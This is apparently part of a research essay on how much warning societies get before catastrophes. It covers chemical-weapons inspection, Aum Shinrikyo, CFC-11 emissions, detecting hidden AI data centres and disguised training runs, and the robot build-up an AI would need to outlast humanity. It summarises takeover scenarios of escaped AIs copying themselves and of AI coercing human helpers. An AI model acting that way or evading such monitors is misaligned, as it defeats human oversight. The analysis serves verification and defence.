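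The problem is limited for nuclear weapons because other countries can detect most nuclear tests, and governments that succeed usually want their rivals to know. The programmes most likely to be missing from the record are therefore abandoned ones. But a group that wanted to cause a catastrophe would have no reason to announce that it was ready.

### How inspectors look for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has 193 member countries. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few that haven't joined. Members must declare any stocks and production plants and, every year, civilian factories that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the declarations and sends inspectors. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile.

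Civilian industry is much harder to cover. About 5,000 factories are open to inspection, and the OPCW normally visits about 240 a year. That averages one visit per factory roughly every 20 years, although the OPCW visits the riskiest sites far more often. These visits can confirm that a known factory is being used as its owner says and may deter misuse, but they are too infrequent to catch a quick change of use.

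Any member of the convention with an urgent suspicion can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member country, declared or not. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and must give them some access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The procedure can therefore take about five days, which is very fast by the standards of nuclear diplomacy. But no government used it in the convention's first 25 years. An accusation is a serious diplomatic step, a failed search would embarrass the accuser, and five days may be long enough to clear out a small site.

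Inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on honest declarations. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a nerve-agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over its declared stocks. Inspectors soon found gaps in its account, and later attacks showed that it had kept or rebuilt some capability. Syria had declared 27 sites, but after the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 might have been involved.

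A private group that hides its work from its own government won't appear in any declaration, so neighbours, suppliers and police have to find it.

### What people saw of Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement that came to believe an apocalypse was approaching and decided to help bring it about. On 20 March 1995 its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. By then the group had been committing serious crimes for more than five years, and many people had noticed that something was wrong.

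In November 1989, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer preparing a case against the group, along with his wife and baby son. The family vanished, and a badge of the kind Aum members wore was in their flat, but the local police didn't treat the group as the main suspect.

In the summer of 1993, neighbours of an Aum building in the Kameido district of Tokyo complained to the city about a terrible smell. Members refused to let officials inside. The officials took a sample from the outside of the building, found no grounds to force their way in, and stored the sample. Scientists who tested it years later found that the group had been trying to spread anthrax. The strain was harmless, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

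That September, customs officers in Perth stopped a party of Aum members on their way to a remote sheep station the group had bought in Western Australia. The members were carrying dangerous chemicals in mislabelled containers. A court fined two of them, and the rest went on to the station.

The clearest sign of Aum's chemical programme came on 27 June 1994, when a nerve agent killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto. Police first suspected a local man, Yoshiyuki Kono, because he kept chemicals at home. He had called for help, and his wife was among the victims. In July, neighbours of Aum's compound near Mount Fuji complained of fumes. Police traced large chemical purchases to companies that the group controlled. The purchases were legal, and to the sellers they had looked like ordinary orders from registered firms. In November, a police laboratory found chemical traces in soil from near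 the compound that linked the site to the Matsumoto attack.

The police had physical evidence about four months before the subway attack but didn't raid the compound in that time. One reason was that Aum was a registered religious organisation. Japan's government had persecuted religious groups before 1945, and the post-war authorities were very reluctant to be seen doing so again. Aum also sued and harassed its critics. The evidence was scattered because each of Japan's prefectures has its own police force. One was looking for the Sakamoto family, a second was investigating Matsumoto, and the compound was in the territory of a third. Making a nerve agent wasn't a specific crime in Japan until parliament passed a law against it in April 1995. Hardly anyone expected a religious movement to make nerve agents, since none had done so before.

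On 1 January 1995 the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a national newspaper, reported the soil evidence. Aum responded by dismantling equipment and destroying most of what it had made, which may well have made the subway attack less deadly. But Aum also learned from the article that the police were close. When members kidnapped a man in Tokyo at the end of February, the capital's large police force finally had a case of its own and planned a raid for 22 March. Aum expected the raid and attacked the subway two days before it.

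The subway attack came 266 days after the Matsumoto attack. A fast investigation with clear legal powers could have been completed several times in that period. The signs were strong, but no single office had all of them and the authority to act on them. Better sensors would have done little to fix that, but a rule automatically referring unexplained chemical poisonings to a national team could have helped a lot.

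### A banned gas in the air: CFC-11

Police had to get close to Aum's compound to collect evidence, but some industrial activity can be detected from thousands of kilometres away because the gases it releases mix throughout the atmosphere.

Manufacturers once widely used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer and warms the climate. Under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, countries agreed to end almost all production by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly for decades. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and a group of research institutes each run an international network that measures such gases in air collected at remote stations.

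| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2012–2013 | Emissions start to rise |
| May 2018 | Stephen Montzka and colleagues report the rise in *Nature* |
| July 2018 | The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports that Chinese foam makers admit using CFC-11 |
| May 2019 | Matthew Rigby and colleagues trace much of the rise to eastern China |
| 2019 | Global emissions fall back to about the level of 2008–2012 |
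| February 2021 | Two research teams publish evidence of the fall |

Montzka and colleagues calculated that CFC-11 emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before, a rise of roughly 25 percent. They had not seen a factory, but they noticed that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had been. Detection took more than five years in large part because they had to work from this indirect evidence and rule out other explanations, such as changes in air circulation or faster demolition of old buildings.

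Finding the source was quicker because investigators and atmospheric scientists worked on it separately. The Environmental Investigation Agency took only two months to find companies willing to say what they used. Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace the emissions back along the winds. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody could locate the rest, because many parts of the world have no station close enough.

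The Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers. Global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019. The response therefore took between one and two years from the first scientific report. It helped that the offenders were ordinary businesses saving money on materials, that they had no plan to harm anyone, and that the government was able to shut them down.

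This makes secrecy very implausible in RAND's greenhouse-gas case, which would need hundreds of megatons of gas. Releasing 200 megatons over 20 years would mean emitting 10 million tonnes a year, nearly 800 times the rise in annual CFC-11 emissions that scientists detected. At that rate, it would take less than three days to release about 70,000 tonnes, the total extra CFC-11 that had escaped by May 2018. Scientists would probably notice within months, with the delay depending mainly on how quickly air mixes and how often they collect samples.

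However, monitoring networks mostly measure a list of known gases, much as most wastewater programmes test for a list of known viruses, so they could miss a release of an unlisted gas. In 2014 Johannes Laube and colleagues reported four ozone-depleting gases that nobody had detected in the atmosphere before. They found the gases in old air samples and in air trapped in polar snow, and estimated that industry had released more than 74,000 tonnes of the four in total, starting in the 1960s. A very large release of an unlisted gas would still be harder to miss than these were, because it would soon be thousands of times bigger and would begin to trap measurable heat.

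If detection took one year and closing the plants took another year and a half, as with CFC-11, about 25 of the 200 megatons would already be in the air. Even this amount could do enormous and lasting damage because such gases stay in the air so long, though it might not threaten extinction. Governments would still have more than 17 years to prevent the rest, provided they controlled the plants or could destroy them.

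## Could a hidden AI data centre be found before it was used?

Heat could reveal a large AI data centre, much as gas in the air revealed the illegal CFC-11 producers. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to release outdoors using equipment that is visible in satellite pictures. But a small data centre gives off too little heat to stand out, and some dangerous projects would need no new building.

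### Which scenarios need a new data centre?

AI developers use computing power to train a model and then to run copies of it, and training a leading model usually takes the most chips working together. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, the computing power used for such training rises about fivefold a year. xAI trained Grok 4 on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. If the trend held, the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The biggest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million.

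Anyone who wanted to overtake the leading companies in secret would therefore probably have to build something. A government that broke an agreement to stop large training runs might have to as well. The takeover stories mostly skip this step because they start with an AI that already exists. Sable runs unwatched on 2,000 chips, which would draw only about 2 megawatts (MW) at a kilowatt per H100-equivalent. U3 copies itself to networks other people have already set up. Searching for new data centres would mainly help stop somebody from creating such an AI, and would do much less to catch one that had escaped.

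### Who notices the chips, the building and the power?

Very few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make nearly all the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that nobody could build a covert factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Memory is a particular bottleneck in China. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its chip output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

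| Step | Usual time | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips and memory | Several months | A handful of suppliers and their governments |
| Delivering and installing chips | Three to four months from sale to use | Sellers, shippers, customs officers |
| Planning and permits | Varies widely | Local officials, landowners, electricity companies |
| Clearing land and building | About one to three and a half years | Neighbours, construction workers, anyone with satellite pictures |
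| Connecting power | In stages, alongside construction | Electricity companies, turbine suppliers, air-quality regulators |
| Adding cooling equipment | Mostly towards the end | Equipment suppliers, anyone with satellite pictures |

These steps overlap, so adding up the times would overstate the total. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), puts the usual time from concept to opening at 18 to 30 months. The sites in Epoch's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Some of the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

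The best-known exception is xAI's Colossus 1, which the company reportedly built in 122 days after being told it would take two years. xAI saved time by starting with a disused factory. If the point of no return is the day a site switches on, and a response takes 90 days, a two-year build would leave about 640 days to detect the site, while a 122-day build would leave 32. Building six times faster would therefore make the detection window 20 times shorter.

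The real window is probably somewhat longer, because training a leading model takes months after the site opens. A government could still stop the project by closing the site during those months, but not once somebody has copied the finished model elsewhere.

Ordinary commercial secrecy makes early signs hard to interpret. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that the United States has a public list of planned power plants but not of planned data centres, and that developers use holding companies to conceal their identity for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. An anonymous buyer who wants a large plot and a lot of electricity is therefore more likely to be a well-known technology company than a secret project.

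Power equipment can be more revealing. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site, when its permits covered 15. Residents complained, xAI started removing the extra turbines, and by October a satellite picture showed 12. This took a few months, but the site's purpose and owner were already publicly known, and local regulators had authority over it.

### What satellite pictures showed at Horinger

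Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electricity substation nearby. Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much power the chips inside can use. Epoch's figures were between 77 and 118 percent of the other estimates it had for comparison.

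*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used this method on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so it probably doesn't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for about 286 MW of computing equipment. Cottier and Bye judged that three of the four were running, since the pictures showed water vapour over some towers and the coloured ghosts that fans leave when they are turning.

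Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the construction:

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing begins after an official ceremony |
| 24 February 2025 | First building structurally complete |
| 11 June 2025 | First building operating |
| 12 May 2026 | Second building operating |
| 18 August 2026 | Third building operating |
| Late December 2026 | Fourth building expected to start |

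The first building at Horinger took 20 months from land clearing to operation. That would have been enough time for a fairly slow response, but the site was never a secret. Epoch published its full study on 6 November 2026, about 17 months after the first building started operating. The study is strong evidence that outsiders can reconstruct a known site's history, but much weaker evidence that they could find an unknown site in time. FAS also considers satellite pictures better for following construction than for finding data centres.

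Early detection is difficult because the most distinctive equipment arrives late. In February 2025, one of the southern buildings at Horinger was structurally complete except for several cooling towers. The missing towers appear in a picture from March 2026, and the building was operating by 12 May. An analyst who waited for all the towers before raising the alarm might have given only two months' warning.

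The same problem arose early in construction at a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A picture from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards there, five months before the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre. The yards were easy to see, but nothing about them suggested computers. Later pictures were more useful. One showed unfinished foundations 18 days before Khazna said, in April 2025, that the steel structures were complete.

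Satellite images are also a poor way to count chips. Cottier and Bye combined the cooling estimate with Huawei's chip sales, assuming a four-month lag between sale and use. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of Colossus 2, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger would have about a third of the capacity used to train Grok 4 at the low end of that range and more than the full amount at the high end.

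### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory asked at what size hidden data centres become too hard to find. The Observatory criticised RAND's focus on extinction.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Outward appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, on a building of only about 2,000 square metres |
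| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The largest of these data centres would need cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An array of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore worth investigating. A data centre with a tenth as many chips would need only the kind of cooling that many ordinary buildings have.

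The main test used a classifier that Joshua Clymer, who also wrote the U3 story, built to find data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its test set but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones.

The 10 MW limit is imprecise because the test set had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results would fit a limit of 4 MW just as well. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable, since a classifier that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single analysis using open sources and doesn't establish the smallest size anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may be able to find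 smaller sites.

For now, a search that relied on cooling equipment could also miss some fairly large sites. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, even though Amazon isn't trying to hide it. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

Large data centres are also easier to pick out from electricity records than small ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could check that many sites, along with the smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines that draw similar amounts of power. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 MW, and so do millions of ordinary American businesses. At that size, even a very accurate test would produce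 far more false alarms than discoveries.

### Where are the chips?

Researchers can also look for hidden sites by tracking chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

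This limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s would fill ten sites of 100,000 each, or one site nearly as large as Colossus 2. The chips are more likely to be scattered among small buyers with nothing to hide, but sales figures alone aren't enough to confirm that.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, either. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 15 percent for the share of chips that Epoch had traced to known large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* gave the same figure in November 2025. By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the earlier gap therefore consisted of sites that nobody had yet catalogued. Epoch still warns that obscure sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing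 power.

These figures describe sites that mostly weren't being hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten write that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They say that they didn't investigate concealment thoroughly and that what it could achieve is very uncertain. They also consider only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles, how rival governments would check each other, and what anyone would do after finding a violation.

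The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more optimistic about detecting a secret operation spread over many sites during an international AI pause. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely that an evader could keep such an operation secret". MIRI advocates such a pause, so it has an interest in showing that governments could enforce one. But its conclusion is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's, because they find that physical detection is weak for small data centres, whereas MIRI assumes that chips are already closely monitored.

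### Tracking chips and people instead of buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They write that a determined government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, and that better methods of training across distant sites may let many such clusters work as one. Starting at the factory makes sense because chips can be made in only a few places and are hard to find once they are inside an ordinary building.

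Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view after comparing eight proposals for international agreements. If every new chip goes straight to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Chips already in circulation by then are the hardest to account for, and each year without tracking adds millions more.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The researchers class satellite pictures as a less robust supplement to these six.

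The layers that rely on people need little new technology, and people exposed most of the known covert nuclear programmes. A large data centre involves many people who could expose it. About 3,000 were working on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. A 5,000-chip cluster needs far fewer people, and Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

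The technical tools aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding secure monitoring devices to existing servers would take one to three years, and that designing more secure chips and deploying enough of them would take two to five. Both would take at least as long as building a data centre. Governments that started work on these tools only after finding a suspicious site would probably get them too late to use there.

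### Can a power meter tell what a known site is doing?

A government or company could also break an agreement inside a publicly known data centre. It might claim that its chips were only running *inference* (answering customers' questions) while it trained a new model on them, and there would be no construction to reveal the training.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the site's power supply could reveal AI training. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at the same pace. Inference has no steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times. The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches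 for tracking a signal whose frequency drifts.

The method was tested on five-minute stretches of simulated power readings. When the operator did not try to disguise the work, the method caught at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of readings from sites doing inference. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of disguising training, and only one often hid it from the meter. In its strongest form, this disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing power to train an equally good model. On the same chips, a three-month run would take about six to eleven months, giving inspectors much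 longer to notice it.

The low false-alarm rate matters because a meter takes so many readings. If 1 percent of five-minute readings gave a false alarm, an innocent site would set off about three a day. If inspectors instead judged each site's readings a whole day at a time, and one day in a thousand gave a false alarm, the 96 sites in Epoch's database would together produce about 35 a year, which inspectors could investigate.

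All of this evidence comes from simulations. The main job in them took 90 percent of the site's AI power, so the detection rates may not hold for smaller runs. Other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm. The results are still encouraging, because an inspector could install such a meter without trusting the operator or seeing any code. But inspectors would first have to know where the site is and get the host government's permission.

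### A falling threshold, and computers that already exist

The computing power needed for a given ability falls as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that it falls about threefold a year, and add that AI that automates research could speed this up. At that threefold rate, a model that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 10,000 in just over two years, about as long as it takes to build a large data centre. A project that needs an easily visible campus today could therefore fit by then into a building close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

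The leading models may still need enormous sites, because companies with more chips can use the same improvements to go further. Satellite monitoring could therefore remain useful for watching the most advanced projects even after it could no longer prevent others from matching today's models. Baker and colleagues think nobody could keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely this way. They see verification as a way to understand new abilities early enough to prepare defences before those abilities spread.

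Renting computing power removes the construction stage. According to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of *South China Morning Post* reporting, Chinese users have remote access to foreign computing power equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026, with 2.8 million forecast for the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Epoch's estimate for Horinger. Satellites can photograph the buildings that house this capacity but can't show who is using it from another country. Epoch often can't tell who is renting a data centre even when it knows the building well.

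Cloud companies could make up for the missing signs of construction by responding quickly. They can suspend an account almost at once, whereas closing a building in another country might take months of diplomacy or a military strike. But they have to know who the customer is and have some reason for suspicion. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs "know your customer" checks or something similar, because without them its government can't tell how China is using the computing power. These checks wouldn't cover a company that trained a dangerous model on its own machines. Its employees, and any inspectors it had let in, would be most likely to notice.

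## Would a robot workforce take long enough to build to serve as a warning?

Even an AI with all the computing power it could use, rented or stolen, would depend on people to keep the computers running. Technicians repair power stations and replace failed chips, miners dig up raw materials, and chip plants employ thousands of specialists. If everyone died, the electricity would soon fail and the AI would stop. An AI that aimed to outlast humanity would therefore first need machines to do this work, and building millions of them should take years and be very hard to miss.

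In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing non-profit METR, defined the end point of such a build-up as AI whose machines could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Cotra's test is whether the AIs could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to repair power stations and data centres, and eventually mine quartz, refine it into silicon, make new chips and put up buildings to house them.

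An AI clever enough to do all this could still fail the test. If people were still maintaining the power stations, it might not build and place enough robots before the grid failed, though Cotra says it might find a creative way out. Self-sufficiency depends both on the AI's intelligence and on where the machines are, which outsiders can observe.

### What Cotra and Lee disagree about

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

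Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread more slowly than people expect. Six years before the debate, he watched delivery robots carry lunches around George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. He doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough, and the company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots have further to go. They lack anything like the human hand, and they would need to work for decades, whereas a prototype may break down after a few days. Once somebody has a prototype with all the necessary abilities, Lee expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies.

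Cotra thinks poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful without anyone rebuilding them. That would shorten the warning as well as the forecast timeline, because part of the workforce would already be in place when it became capable. If Lee is right about the hardware, people would instead see a new generation of robots coming off production lines for years.

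They also disagree about how hard it would be for AI to acquire workers' unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those jobs by then, because automating them is profitable, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

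Lee and Cotra would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable the robots are. Lee would look especially at cost and ease of repair, and Cotra at robot hands. But they would interpret rapid automation with few humanoids differently. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and a person to do the rest, so he would take this as a sign that people remain essential. Cotra would count any machine, humanoid or not, that takes over work in the chain of industries that makes and powers AI.

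### How many robots are there?

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9 percent in 2025, to 5 million. At that rate, the stock doubles every eight years. Most of the robots in China are fixed machines built for one purpose, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, and such machines could not staff a power station.

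Humanoid robots are far rarer, but their numbers are growing much faster. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 and projects more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 2025 figure. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese report of Counterpoint's later data, puts the year's total at more than 38,000 by the end of September.

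Few of these robots do anything an AI would need for its survival. In the first half of 2026, 13 percent of shipments went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing, while more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. MERICS cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. If that means output per hour, it isn't much of an obstacle, since a robot working all 168 hours of the week would still do about twice as much as a person working 40. Reliability is a bigger problem, as Lee argues, because few machines can run that long without repairs.

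### A worked example of doubling

Suppose companies make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and output then doubles every year. Suppose also that an AI would need 10 million of them to replace the people it depends on. That number is only illustrative, but that many robots running around the clock would work about as many hours as 40 million people on a 40-hour week, and Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people.

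| Year | Humanoids made that year | Total made since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2028 | 200,000 | 350,000 |
| 2030 | 800,000 | 1.55 million |
| 2032 | 3.2 million | 6.35 million |
| 2033 | 6.4 million | 12.75 million |

The total passes 10 million in 2033. It would pass that mark in 2030 if output doubled every six months instead, and in 2038 if output doubled every two years. If each robot lasted only a year, the working fleet would still reach 10 million in 2034. But if each lasted only a week, the fleet wouldn't reach that size until about 2040, which is why Lee's point about repairs is a strong one.

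Yearly doubling is slower than growth in 2026 but faster than some industry forecasts. The market researcher IDC (2026) expects shipments of more than 510,000 robots in 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that Omdia, another research firm, thinks shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s. In the AI 2027 scenario, production reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028, which would require output to double about every four months from its 2026 level.

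A seven-year build-up would give less warning than its length suggests, because most of the robots arrive near the end. Suppose a response takes three years, perhaps because governments have to negotiate limits and retrain workers displaced by robots. It would have to start in 2030, when there would be only about 1.2 million humanoids, fewer than a quarter of the number of industrial robots at work in 2025. If the number of humanoids doubled every six months, the response would have to start when there were only about 140,000.

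Poor counting can use up some of the warning time. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports one count of 19,100 humanoids worldwide and another of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese industry report that puts China's total above 40,000. The highest figure is about twice the lowest, so in the example an observer who trusted the wrong one would misjudge the timing by a year. The counts differ this much even though the companies want publicity and nobody is trying to hide the robots.

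### How fast could production grow?

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from the Oxford-based institute Forethought, estimates how quickly robots could multiply once AI can control them as well as people control their bodies. One method starts from the fact that American manufacturers' buildings and equipment are worth about twice what they produce in a year. If all that output were more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought shortens this to roughly a year or less to account for factories running day and night and better management by AI. It later suggests that the first real doublings would take a few years, and that doublings might eventually take days or weeks, by analogy with how fast insects and rats breed.

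Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used much more detailed data. American government tables record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and further data show how much equipment each one holds. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he used these data to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it put everything it made into making more. He found that with today's methods it would double every 1.2 years, or every 0.9 years if plants ran around the clock as in wartime. Harder mining, costlier energy and construction delays bring the second figure back to 1.2 years, and letting people consume part of the output raises it to about 2.2. In a later part, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if producers also change their methods to suit robots.

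These rates describe an economy that is already automated and specialised in heavy industry. Getting there would take longer, which would leave more time for a warning. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double even if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today. Electricity output would double in about four years. Robot production, which starts from almost nothing, could still reach tens of millions within a few years.

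American aircraft production in the Second World War shows what determined governments can do with existing industry. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 48,000 in 1942 and 96,000 in 1944. Output doubled every eight months for the first two years, then only once in the next two. Car makers were a large part of this effort. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941, completed its first bombers there in autumn 1942, and was finishing about one an hour in 1944. So a leading car company, with government money and a clear design to work from, still needed about a year and a half to complete its first bombers and three years to reach full production.

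That conversion was impossible to miss because the government halted civilian car production in February 1942. A robot build-up might displace so little car production that buyers would never notice. If a humanoid weighs 60 kilograms, 10 million of them contain about as much material as 400,000 cars, and the world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year.

Specialised supplies are more likely than raw materials to slow the build-up. Binder gives the example of machine tools, which cut and shape parts for other machines, and expects investors to outbid everyone else for them and for construction workers. A reader of the series suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck but probably wouldn't prevent fairly fast growth. Robots' motors use rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of the strongest kind. In April 2025 Elon Musk said Chinese export controls on magnets were affecting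 Tesla's humanoid robot. Each of these shortages would be visible in prices and waiting lists well before there were many robots.

### Could an AI manage with fewer robots?

The argument from dependence concerns extinction, but an AI could take power long before it could survive without people. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical work. Forethought expects a stage in which AI directs human workers, using phones and sensors to advise each one as they work, and guesses that this alone could raise physical output about tenfold. That growth would not require new robots, so it wouldn't show up in a count of robots.

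People could also fill the last gaps in an otherwise automated system. In the debate, Cotra asks about a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Lee agrees that AI could run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything, if people tolerated it. But Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs are too scattered for a small group. For example, if the AI needed something from a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be at that mine.

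Lee's objection is convincing as long as AI depends on something like the present world economy, because a workforce of tens of millions would have great power to refuse. The objection is much weaker if AI needs far fewer people. An AI that needed only 10,000 would have to persuade, pay or threaten about one person in every 800,000. Cotra argues that a few willing or coerced helpers become a serious concern once the requirement falls to thousands or hundreds.

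An AI might also need less than a whole economy. A small base could run on existing chips and spare parts for a time, but it would gradually break down unless it grew large enough to make its own. Buying a thousand humanoids for it wouldn't stand out. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports a forecast that one company may have nearly a thousand in a single Chinese operator's theme parks by the end of the year. The base's links to mines, power and chip plants would be more revealing than its robots.

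Cotra also takes seriously a route with hardly any robots, in which a far more intelligent AI directs laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee thinks this might take decades. If it worked sooner, watching factories would give no warning.

### A build-up that people welcome

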